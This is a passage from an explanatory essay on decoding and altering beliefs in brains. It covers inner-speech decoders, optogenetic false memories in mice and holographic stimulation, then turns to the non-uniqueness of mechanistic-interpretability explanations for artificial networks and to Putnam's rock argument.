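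Kunz and colleagues tested seven short words. They showed each word on a screen and removed it before the participant began to imagine saying it, which makes a purely visual explanation less likely than in the digit experiment. For T12, a 68-year-old woman, the decoder was right 72.6% of the time when she imagined the movements of speaking and 97.9% of the time when she tried to speak aloud, compared with 14.3% expected by chance.

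These experiments offer different numbers of options, so their accuracies are hard to compare directly. If all N options are equally likely and a decoder with accuracy A spreads its mistakes evenly, each answer provides

log₂ N + A log₂ A + (1 − A) log₂ [(1 − A) / (N − 1)] bits

This gives the following figures:

| Task | Recording | Options | Accuracy | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
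| Imagined digits, one man | MEG | 10 | 22.6% | 0.10 bits |
| Imagined words, T12 | Implanted electrodes | 7 | 72.6% | 1.25 bits |
| Imagined syllables, nine patients | Surface electrodes | 6 | 80.4% | 1.42 bits |

Electrodes inside the skull provided more than ten times as much information per answer as the scanner outside it, though the tasks were not identical. Even the electrodes' 1.42 bits per answer is too little to distinguish three equally likely options with certainty.

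When people imagine whole sentences, a decoder can combine information from many words. In the same study, three participants silently spoke sentences they were given, and a decoder turned them into text in real time with the help of a language model. With a vocabulary of 50 words, its word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two of the participants also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%. This is good evidence that motor cortex carries information about the words of inner speech, since a language model with no brain data would be unlikely to produce the right sentence from such a large vocabulary.

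Inner speech produced patterns of activity similar to those for attempts to say the same words, but weaker. A separate difference in average activity, which Kunz and colleagues call a motor-intent dimension, distinguished trying to speak from imagining it. This difference was present even in T17, a man who could move only his eyes and made no visible movement when he tried to speak. A recording could therefore show something about whether he was trying to speak or only imagining it, as well as which word was involved.

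### Thoughts that nobody dictated

In all these tasks the experimenters had to choose the words, because training a decoder requires recordings with known contents. Marquardt and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because training a decoder for a person's spontaneous inner monologue would require a transcript that only a working decoder could provide. Asking people afterwards what they thought doesn't give precise enough timing. Someone who reports having thought "I like bananas" can't say whether the thought came 400 or 1,500 milliseconds earlier, and the useful part of an EEG signal lasts for tens of milliseconds.

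Kunz and colleagues partly avoided this problem by setting tasks in which people were likely to talk to themselves without being told to. T12 memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. A decoder identified each arrow's direction from activity in the speech area of her brain with above-chance accuracy. It failed when she had only one arrow to remember and when she copied a line drawing that required similar hand movements. This suggests that she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself and that the decoder was not just detecting her plans to move her hand. The signal also grew stronger when the researchers asked her to remember the arrows in words rather than as a picture. Another participant, T16, showed a similar but weaker effect.

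In another task, T15 and T16 counted shapes of a particular colour in a crowded grid. The researchers restricted the decoder's output to number words, and the decoded numbers tended to increase during each trial. An ordinary language model might have produced this pattern, since "three" often follows "two", so the researchers used one that treated each number separately. They found no such increase when they applied the same method to sentences that were not about counting.

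Of the results discussed here, these come closest to reading a spontaneous thought. The researchers did not tell participants to use inner speech, but the task largely determined what they would say to themselves. The decoder produced more words when participants were given looser prompts, such as to think of a favourite film quotation, than when they were asked to clear their minds. But the output was "largely gibberish", with an occasional plausible phrase, and Kunz and colleagues declined to publish it because they could not tell whether it reflected what the participants were thinking. They add that some people's private thoughts may not take the form of definite words, in which case a better speech decoder would not find them.

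### New people and unwilling people

A decoder that needs hours of training on each person can only be used on someone who has completed that training. Doctrow reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that Tang and colleagues' decoder could only work for the person they had trained it on. Lévy and colleagues trained Brain2Qwerty on all their volunteers together, but they included a separate layer for each one and tested it on new sentences from the same people.

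Recordings from other people can still improve a decoder. *Text without typing* reports that in the nine-person typing study, the median word error rate was 66.5% when the decoder was trained on one person alone and 47.8% when it was trained on all nine. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) combined data from 723 people who read or listened to five million words in total, and their decoder could identify some words that were absent from its training data. Brains evidently have enough in common that training a decoder on some people helps it decode others. With more data, the training needed for each new person might shrink from hours to minutes, so the need for long training is weak protection for privacy.

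People can also resist decoding, which is reassuring for privacy. Doctrow reports that the fMRI decoder failed to reproduce a story when volunteers named and imagined animals, or told themselves a different story, while listening. The sound still reached their ears, so a decoder that only picked up the brain's response to sound should have kept working. Its failure suggests that it depended on what the volunteers were attending to, which is closer to their thoughts than sensory input is.

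Decoders that Kunz and colleagues trained only on attempted speech, recorded with implanted electrodes, also recovered some words from inner speech, so a person using one to talk might accidentally reveal private words. The researchers found they could prevent this by training the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, or by having it ignore everything until the user silently said a chosen keyword, which it detected with 98.75% accuracy in tests with T12. Both protections worked well, but they are part of the device's software, and whoever controls it could remove them.

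In most of the other experiments, a volunteer could stop the decoder from working just by not doing the task. Someone told to imagine one syllable can imagine another, and a typist can stop typing. It is less clear how someone trying to count many shapes could avoid counting silently.

### Whether anyone has read an unexpressed belief

Researchers have recovered the gist of stories people heard, sentences as they typed them, and words they deliberately imagined. They have also found signs that people were counting or rehearsing without being asked to. None of these experiments shows that researchers have read a belief the person had not put into words.

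Better decoding of inner speech would not by itself reveal what people believe, because they can have a sentence in their heads without believing it, like Dennett with his line from Chekhov. Kunz's participants silently said sentences only because a screen had displayed them. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* describes everyday mind reading as a chain of inferences, first from what people say and do to a mental state, and then often from that state to something further. A speech decoder adds an inference at the start, from brain recordings to silent words, and someone still has to infer a belief from those words.

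An experiment could test for the belief directly. Suppose each of 20 volunteers learns about a kiosk where they will later collect their payment. They see two notices equally often, each giving a different closing time, and learn that one is out of date. The experimenters choose both times at random from eight possibilities, so a language model can't help to guess them. A few days later, each volunteer is scanned while looking at photographs of the kiosk and answering questions about its colour and shape, with no mention of closing times.

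The decoder may learn from recordings of the same volunteers thinking about other places and times, but not from anything about the kiosk. It must then name the time each volunteer believes the kiosk closes. The experimenters must record its answers before anyone asks the volunteers or sees when they go to collect their money. Both times are associated with the kiosk, so a decoder that detected only the association would have to guess between them. It would be right for 17 or more of the 20 volunteers only about once in 800 attempts.

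A decoder that passed would have identified a particular proposition and the volunteer's attitude to it, without a cue that revealed either. The experimenters could then tell half the volunteers that the old notice had been correct and repeat the scan. If the decoder was detecting the belief, its output should change for those volunteers and stay the same for the rest. Failure would be less informative than success, because a belief that a volunteer isn't using during the scan may leave no trace in a recording of brain activity. If the decoder failed, the experimenters could repeat the test while the volunteers silently planned their trip to the kiosk.

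## Whether a brain can be changed reliably at fine scale

A decoder that passed the kiosk test would show that some pattern of brain activity correlates with a belief about closing times. But the volunteer's brain might make no more use of that pattern than Dennett's locust made of the signals about its wings. To find out, an experimenter has to change the activity and see what happens.

If an experimenter artificially produces a pattern of neural activity and the animal does what it does when the pattern occurs naturally, that is good evidence that its brain uses the pattern, but what the pattern represents may still be unclear. Suppose a mouse has learned to lick a spout when it sees vertical stripes, and it also licks when an experimenter activates the neurons that respond to them. The mouse may be seeing stripes, feeling an urge to lick, or noticing something odd that it has learned to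 associate with water.

### Controlling chosen neurons with light

Most neurons do not respond to light. In optogenetics, experimenters give them the gene for an opsin, a light-sensitive protein found in microbes, often by injecting a virus that carries it. Light then lets charged particles into the cell, which makes it fire. Light from a simple optical fibre activates every nearby cell that has the protein, so experimenters choose which cells fire by controlling which ones make the protein.

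Holographic stimulation instead selects cells by where the light lands. In the usual method, described in the 2026 review *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application*, a liquid-crystal device delays different parts of a laser beam by different amounts, so the beam forms a bright spot on each chosen neuron. Each spot traces a small spiral over the cell body. The method relies on the same two-photon effect that lets microscopes focus inside the brain. In *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, Marshel, Kim and colleagues (2019) aimed at 160 neurons in six groups, one group every millisecond, and 124 of the neurons responded.

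### A false memory in mice

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a place where nothing bad had happened to them. They used a genetic switch that makes recently active neurons produce an opsin, and a drug in the food that turns the switch off. The experiment had three steps:

1. Without the drug, a mouse explored box A. Neurons that were active there, in a part of the hippocampus called the dentate gyrus, began to make the opsin. The mouse then went back on the drug.
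2. The next day, the mouse received foot shocks in a different box, B, while light reactivated the neurons labelled in box A.
3. Over the following two days, the team put the mouse in box A and in an unfamiliar box, C, and measured how much it froze, which is how mice show fear.

The eight mice froze more in box A than they had before the shocks, but not in box C. Six control mice, which had the same treatment but no opsin, did not freeze more in box A. In a second version of the experiment, the mice had visited both A and C before the shocks, and again froze only in A. When the team labelled the neurons for box C instead, the mice froze in C and not in A, so the fear depended on which neurons the light had activated.

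The memory also affected where the mice chose to go. Given two connected chambers, they avoided the one linked to the neurons that the team had reactivated during shocks elsewhere. But the change was imprecise, because these mice also froze less in box B, where the shocks had really happened, than mice that had received the same shocks without the light.

The same procedure failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. The sets of cells activated by boxes A and C overlapped by about 30% there, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may rely more on when its neurons fire. If so, activating the right cells at the wrong times would not be enough.

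This is strong evidence that the labelled cells contribute to a memory of box A. However, the mouse's visit to the box determined which cells were labelled, so the experimenters did not have to work out how its brain represents the box. *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles*, a review of such experiments, adds that it is unclear whether artificial reactivation involves the same memory content as natural recall.

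### Artificial sights

Experiments on vision come closer to writing in a known code, because experimenters can find out beforehand what each neuron responds to. Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, trained mice to lick when they saw stripes moving in one direction and not when they saw stripes at right angles to these. The team identified a group of about 14 neurons in visual cortex that fired together in response to the "lick" stripes, and scored each mouse by

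score = (share of "lick" trials with a lick) − (share of "don't lick" trials with a lick)

When the stripes were faint, the mice scored 58% on average, and 83% when the team also activated two well-connected neurons from the group, which tended to activate the rest. When the stripes were clearer, activating 6 to 13 neurons from outside the group lowered the score from 82% to 67%. Both results suggest that the mice were using this group to decide.

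The team then stimulated the two neurons while the mice looked at a blank grey screen. This recalled the whole group in only about 5% of attempts. The mice responded correctly in 71% of those cases, and in 18% of the cases where only part of the group fired. Over all attempts, the rate was therefore about

0.05 × 71% + 0.95 × 18% ≈ 21%

The difference between 71% and 18% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters could not choose which attempts would recall the group. A mouse that was alert and ready to lick might have been more likely both to complete the pattern and to respond. *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state* (2024) gives some reason to suspect this.

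Rafael Yuste, the senior researcher, told Drug Target Review that such results may bring us closer to understanding what a perception is, "or what is a thought". The experiment bears on perception, but licking in response to stripes is very different from having a thought about a bank.

Marshel and colleagues activated more neurons and gave the mice a harder task. They selected groups of about 40 neurons that responded most strongly to either vertical or horizontal stripes, then activated one group or the other without showing any stripes. Neurons that the light had not targeted responded much as they did to real stripes. Only one of seven mice told the two groups apart in its first session. The other six learned to do so after several sessions in which the stimulation accompanied faint stripes.

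Because the mice were trained, they may have just learned what to do when they felt an unfamiliar event in their heads. Mice can learn this. *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* describes mice trained to report direct stimulation of the cortex, and a review, *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits*, puts the number of neurons needed at around a dozen. But Marshel and colleagues also tried groups of previously unstimulated neurons with the same preferences, and all three mice they tested responded correctly. Randomly chosen groups worked less well. The mice therefore probably experienced something like stripes.

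Reversing the task would be a better test. After the training, experimenters could use real stripes to teach the mice to lick for horizontal instead of vertical, without stimulating any neurons. If activating the "vertical" neurons makes a mouse see vertical stripes, the mouse should not lick the first time the experimenters activate those neurons after this retraining. If activating them only triggers a learned urge to lick, the mouse should lick as before.

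### The best recent work

By 2025, experimenters could recreate a mouse brain's response to a visual illusion without showing the picture. Some arrangements of notched circles make people see the edges of a shape that isn't there, and mice respond to such illusory edges too. Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*, found that about 4% of neurons in the upper layers of mouse visual cortex responded to an illusory bar but not to the same pieces rearranged so that the bar disappeared. Activating these cells with nothing on the screen recreated the wider pattern of activity that the illusion produces in those layers, but activating cells that respond to the separate pieces did not. The experimenters had therefore targeted the interpretation of the picture rather than its parts, although recreating the pattern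 does not prove that the mice saw a bar.

*Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several areas of the cortex at once. The instrument can stimulate chosen neurons anywhere in a field about three millimetres wide while recording thousands of others. In one test, 70% of the targeted cells responded.

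They also checked how closely artificial activity resembled the real thing. They trained a decoder on responses to stripes at four angles, then gave it the activity that followed when they stimulated neurons preferring one of those angles. It named the matching angle 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. If its mistakes were spread evenly, each answer provided

log₂ 4 + 0.316 log₂ 0.316 + 0.684 log₂ (0.684 / 3) ≈ 0.016 bits

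out of a possible 2. The resemblance was real but very slight, even for one of the simplest contents a visual system can have.

### What patients report

Unlike mice, people can describe what stimulation does to them. From the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied small currents to the exposed brains of patients who were awake during epilepsy surgery. Depending on where he applied the current, they reported tingling, flashes of light or sounds. When he stimulated the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, some seemed to hear music or relive a scene from their past. By 1963 he had counted such experiences in only 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes he had stimulated, or about 8%.

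Stimulating the same point again sometimes brought back the same scene and sometimes a different one. How often each happened is hard to estimate reliably, because surgeons choose their sites for medical reasons and have little time to stimulate them again. The patients also had epilepsy, which may have made such experiences more likely.

Simple visual effects are more dependable. Marshel and colleagues note that currents in the primary visual cortex have made patients see spots of light, patterns, shapes, motion and colours. An electrode there usually produces a spot in the same part of the visual field each time, and designers of visual prostheses rely on this. In 2021, a team led by Eduardo Fernández in Spain reported implanting 96 tiny electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex for six months. She could recognise some letters when the team stimulated several electrodes at once.

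Even a small electrode activates many neurons at once, including some whose fibres only pass nearby. Electrical stimulation can still make a person see a spot of light, because neighbouring neurons in human visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Researchers have not found a comparable map of a person's beliefs, such as beliefs about opening hours.

### Percepts and beliefs

The same percept can lead to different beliefs, depending on what else the person believes. Suppose a surgeon made Ruth see a notice on the bank's door saying "closes at six". She might believe it. But if she knew she was lying in an operating theatre with electrodes in her head, she would probably conclude that the electrodes had produced the notice and go on believing that the bank closes at five. Penfield's patients usually knew where they were even while they seemed to hear an orchestra.

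To install the belief directly, the surgeon would have to change what Ruth would say, when she would leave work, and what would surprise her, without changing her wish to pay in the cheque. The false memory in mice has some of these features, since it lasted for days and affected more than one kind of behaviour. But its content is vague, since the mice may have remembered shocks in box A or only felt dread there.

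The method also needed real events to supply both halves of the association. The equivalent for Ruth would be to activate the neurons that represent her bank while she read that the library closes at six. She might then think of six o'clock whenever she thought of the bank, without believing that the bank closes at six.

A false notice on the real door would work much better. Ruth would read it, and her brain would make the changes the new belief required, in the right places and without disturbing much else. A surgeon who wanted to produce the same belief by stimulating neurons would have to know what those changes were.

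### Aim, spread and side effects

The light does not fall only on its target. Abdeladim and colleagues measured how far a spot could move away from a neuron and still produce at least half the full response. More power made the targets respond more reliably but widened this zone:

| Laser power | Targeted cells that responded | Height of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 milliwatts | 29% | 35 micrometres |
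| 1 milliwatt | 82% | 46 micrometres |
| 2 milliwatts | 98% | 60 micrometres |
| 4 milliwatts | 100% | 66 micrometres |
| 8 milliwatts | 100% | 70 micrometres |

At 2 milliwatts the zone was also about 28 micrometres wide. If it is roughly egg-shaped, its volume is

(π/6) × 28.5² × 59.8 ≈ 25,000 cubic micrometres

If cortex has one neuron per 22-micrometre cube, that zone has room for about 2.4 neurons, or about five at 8 milliwatts. Not every neighbour has the opsin, and a microscope with a smaller field can make the zone smaller. The measurements in *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (2025) imply a zone with room for less than half a neuron. *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo* (Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns how strongly each neuron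 responds to light aimed nearby, then shifts the spots to avoid the wrong cells.

Even if experimenters could stimulate only the neurons they chose, the effect would spread, because neurons pass signals on. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* (2026) reports that making a single neuron fire in a resting mouse led to rapid, widespread excitation in the upper cortex. Abdeladim and colleagues found that the strongly affected cells near their targets were, on average, less active after the stimulation, while those in other areas were more active. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports that whether other cells become more or less active can also depend on how many cells are stimulated. Some of this spread is useful, because it allows experimenters to activate a whole group of neurons by stimulating two of them. But it also means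 that controlling which neurons are stimulated is not enough to control the result.

These optical methods would also require adding a foreign gene to Ruth's neurons and opening her skull to let the light in. Electrical stimulation requires no new genes, but it doesn't let experimenters choose individual cells.

Stimulation can also change the brain it is meant to test. Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, repeatedly activated a set of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. The neurons later began to fire together without stimulation, and still did so on following days. This suggests that lasting changes are possible, but it also makes it hard to try several changes and compare them, because nobody can restore a brain to its earlier state as they could an artificial network.

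Neural codes may also drift, meaning that the neurons that respond to a given thing change over days while the animal's behavior stays the same. EMC², a program that tracks neurons from one recording to the next, was used to follow cells in mouse visual cortex for several days, and only a few remained active throughout. This is only suggestive, because the set of active cells can change without a change in what those cells represent. But if a random 5% of the neurons involved in Ruth's belief took on a different role each day, only about 21% (0.95³⁰) would still have their original role after 30 days, and a surgeon using a month-old map would mostly stimulate the wrong cells.

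Coarse stimulation may be less vulnerable to drift, because a patch of cortex can keep much the same function while individual neurons within it change theirs. *Chronically implantable μLED arrays for optogenetic cortical surface stimulation in mice* (2026) describes implanted lights that activated patches of auditory cortex over 50 to 70 days, and mice learned to respond to one patch and not another. The mice could also keep adjusting to the light's effects, but an experimenter trying to give Ruth a particular belief would not want her to have to adjust.

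### Predicting the effect of a new change

Before changing a brain, an experimenter would want a model that predicts the effect, but current models are not good at this. Sourmpis and colleagues, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, fitted artificial networks to recordings from mice and from simulated circuits, then tested them on interventions they had not been fitted to. The kind of network neuroscientists usually use matched undisturbed activity well but predicted the effects of interventions poorly.

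Sourmpis and colleagues illustrated the problem by simulating two circuits with different wiring but similar activity. A model with the wrong wiring can match that activity, and the mistake shows only when somebody intervenes in the circuit. Predictions improved when the team made each model neuron either excite or inhibit all the cells it connected to, as real neurons generally do, and limited how far connections could reach. Making the model neurons fire in spikes did not clearly help.

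These improvements are worthwhile, but for the real mice the team mainly judged its models by how well they predicted changes in the animals' success at a task. Predicting which of Ruth's beliefs would change and which would stay the same would be much harder. Even for the worm, which has only a few hundred neurons and a complete wiring map, simulations have poorly predicted the effects of stimulating single neurons. A model fitted to many earlier interventions in the same brain might do better, but plasticity and drift would make those results outdated.

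### A test for changing a belief

An experiment with mice could show whether anyone can change a specified belief reliably. Each of 12 mice would learn that a tone means food in one of the five arms of a maze. A computer would then pick one of the other four arms at random for each mouse, and the team would try to make the mouse expect the food there. They could use only brain stimulation, away from the maze and without giving the mouse any food during it. They would then play the tone in the maze, with all the arms empty so that the smell of food could not guide the mouse.

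If the stimulation only erased the old memory and the mice chose at random among the other arms, eight or more of the 12 would go to the right one in only about one experiment in 360. The mice should also find the arm from a new starting point, which would show that the team had not just written in a sequence of turns. A mouse that had just eaten its fill should be less inclined to go, since it would still believe the food was there but would not want it. When a mouse hears a second tone that it had learned to associate with a different arm, it should still go to that arm. The new belief should last for at least a week, and the mouse should give it up after finding the arm empty several times, as it would any other mistaken belief.

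The team might succeed by labelling the neurons that were active when each mouse visited the chosen arm, much as Ramirez and colleagues did with box A. That would show that someone can change a brain precisely without being able to read it. It would be more impressive if the team used the mouse's wiring and recordings of other mice to work out which neurons to stimulate, because they would then have to know how the mouse's brain represents a place they had never watched it visit.

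## Artificial networks: complete access and competing explanations

An experimenter has only one copy of a mouse's brain, but anyone with the files of an artificial network can make a thousand copies, change a different weight in each, and run them all on the same input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that observations of such a network are exact and experiments on it perfectly repeatable, yet researchers often can't explain how it works. Imprecise instruments and damaged specimens therefore can't account for their failure to interpret it.

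Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what neuroscientists would still have to explain if they had the same freedom with brains that researchers have with artificial networks. They note that the main limit on studying artificial networks is computing time. Even 60 neurons form about 10¹⁸ subsets, too many to test one by one, but researchers can check everything in a very small network.

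### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another group had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced its wiring, much as a laboratory maps a piece of brain. This gave a list of 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and their connections. A program could then simulate the chip, including the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated the first ten seconds of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviour.

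They disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each one to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one, and the rest made no difference. Some of the 186 were necessary only for Donkey Kong, but no part of the chip is dedicated to that game. The transistors form general-purpose parts such as adders, and the game's instructions come from a separate memory.

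The recordings were just as easy to misread. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike. The switching rates of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Averaging the switching over whole regions of the chip, to imitate coarse brain recordings, produced rhythms much like those of a brain, but they were by-products of the computation. The team also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. The test correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which collects results. In Pitfall, it did not detect the influence in the other direction. The team also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that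 switches it between reading and writing memory.

An engineer would explain that the processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and that the instruction then makes other parts of the chip do something, such as add two numbers. The engineer would also explain that the arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. The analyses found traces of some of these parts but did not show how they fit together.

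Since engineers do understand the chip, the study shows a failure of methods rather than a limit on what anyone could learn. The trial was also fairly narrow, because the simulated chip only started the games and the team did not write simple programs for it to run. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them, a hypothesis that complete data did not supply. Even an investigator who has a hypothesis may find that several incompatible ones pass the same tests.

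### Two ways to compute XOR

The logical function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute it is to work out "A or B" and "not (A and B)", and output 1 if both are true. Another is to work out "A and not B" and "B and not A", and output 1 if either is true.

| A | B | A or B | not (A and B) | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
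| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs are always the same, so only the intermediate steps can show which method a network uses. The field of mechanistic interpretability looks for such steps and tries to translate the workings of trained networks into algorithms people can understand. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's tests single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability.

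An explanation of this kind must specify where in the network the algorithm is and what the activations there represent. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that includes at least one path from input to output. Méloux and colleagues call a circuit perfect if it gives the right output for every test input after they remove the rest of the network. A mapping assigns activations to values in the algorithm. For example, it might assign the value "true" for "A or B" to any activation above 0.5 in a certain neuron. A mapping is consistent if running part of the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then following the algorithm.

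A stricter test is the interchange intervention, which has three steps:

1. Run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activations of the neurons that supposedly carry out some step of the algorithm.
2. Run the network on another input, called the base, but give those neurons the activations recorded from the source.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether its output matches the network's.

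Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps that match:

IIA = (swaps after which the outputs match) / (swaps tested)

Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1). If the chosen neurons hold "A or B", the swap changes that value from 0 to 1. The value of "not (A and B)" is still 1, so the output becomes 1. If the neurons hold "A and not B", that value is 0 for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the output stays 0. A single swap can therefore distinguish two methods that give the same output for every ordinary input.

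### How many explanations passed

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output to compute XOR. It had only 18 connections, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, which had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as sets of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, with some for each algorithm. Swaps can rule out an algorithm for a given set of neurons, but here they ruled out neither algorithm for the network as a whole.

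Much of this ambiguity comes from choosing which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 for the input (0, 0), 0.4 for (0, 1), 0.6 for (1, 0) and 0.9 for (1, 1). If anything above 0.2 counts as 1, the neuron computes "A or B". If the cut-off is 0.5, it copies A, and if the cut-off is 0.8, it computes "A and B". With three choices for each of six neurons, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations, although not all would be consistent.

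The total of 45,543 exaggerates how different the explanations are. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one neuron, and the same algorithm in two places counts twice. But the total omits interpretations that spread one gate over several neurons and those that only swap the meanings of 0 and 1. A more basic weakness is that a circuit counts as perfect if it works in isolation, which shows that it could perform the task but not that the intact network relies on it.

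The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As each of the two layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation. However, networks that learned several logical functions at once had fewer explanations than those that learned one, at least up to four functions. A brain does far more than compute XOR, so its activity may rule out many interpretations that a toy network allows. It also has far more parts, which could increase the number of interpretations, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

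Researchers have found similar problems in language models, where they can't list every circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the most reassuring result: in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, different circuits for the same task were functionally interchangeable. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven analysis choices that could be defended either way, reports circuits that were not interchangeable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from a model's large components were similar even for unrelated tasks, while circuits built from single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one input to the next. The ambiguity may also depend on the question given to the model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its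 answer was low and less common when it was high.

### Aligning any algorithm with a network

In larger networks, one step of an algorithm may be spread over many neurons that also do other things. Researchers therefore often translate a layer's activations into new variables, swap one of those, and translate back. A computer can learn the translation by adjusting it until the network's output after each swap matches the algorithm's. Most researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the old ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that restriction.

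They proved that any algorithm for a task can be perfectly aligned with any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted off in a list, as pieces of text can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the steps of the algorithm, with at least one left over in each layer.
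- The network solves the task, so its outputs are the same as the algorithm's.

The alignment is perfect for swaps that use values produced by real inputs. Because of the last assumption, the theorem concerns competing explanations of how a network does something when everyone agrees on what it does. It does not imply that a chess program can be aligned with a spell-checker.

A small example shows how an unrestricted translation can do the network's work. Take a network whose first layer only copies A and B, leaving later layers to compute XOR. Now translate the first layer's activations like this:

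(A, B) → (A XOR B, B)

The translation is reversible, because anyone who knows B and A XOR B can work out A. Replacing A XOR B with its value from the source input and translating back always changes the final output to the source's answer. The network therefore passes every interchange test for an algorithm that computes XOR in the first layer, although that layer computes nothing and the translation computes the XOR.

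Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not cover. In one task, a network receives four objects and must determine whether the first pair match each other if and only if the second pair do. An untrained network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80% with the team's most complex translation. For one algorithm, the team failed to find a good alignment even in a trained network, where one must exist in theory. IIA stayed at around 50%, probably because the translation was too small to extract the information the algorithm needed.

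The result was more striking for language models, which reached an IIA of 100% with random weights at all four sizes that Sutter and colleagues tested. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. Only the two larger models learned this task when trained, but an interpreter who relied on the IIA score would conclude that even an untrained model had the algorithm.

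But the translation failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in its training, so it had evidently learned something about those particular names rather than a general method. The linear translations also behaved more sensibly, approaching perfect alignment only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma. Restricting the translation may hide information that a network stores in a non-linear form, but lifting the restriction makes the test almost meaningless. Other researchers have found non-linear storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences, but Geiger and colleagues know of no confirmed case of a large pretrained language model both storing a variable this way and using it.

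### Rocks and walls

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite-state automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. If he was right, describing a brain as running a particular program would say nothing distinctive about it. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07:

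1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because outside influences such as radiation keep changing it.
2. Call its condition during the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇.
3. Take a machine that alternates between states A and B.
4. Let A stand for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇", and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
5. The rock then goes through ABABABA, exactly as the machine would.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

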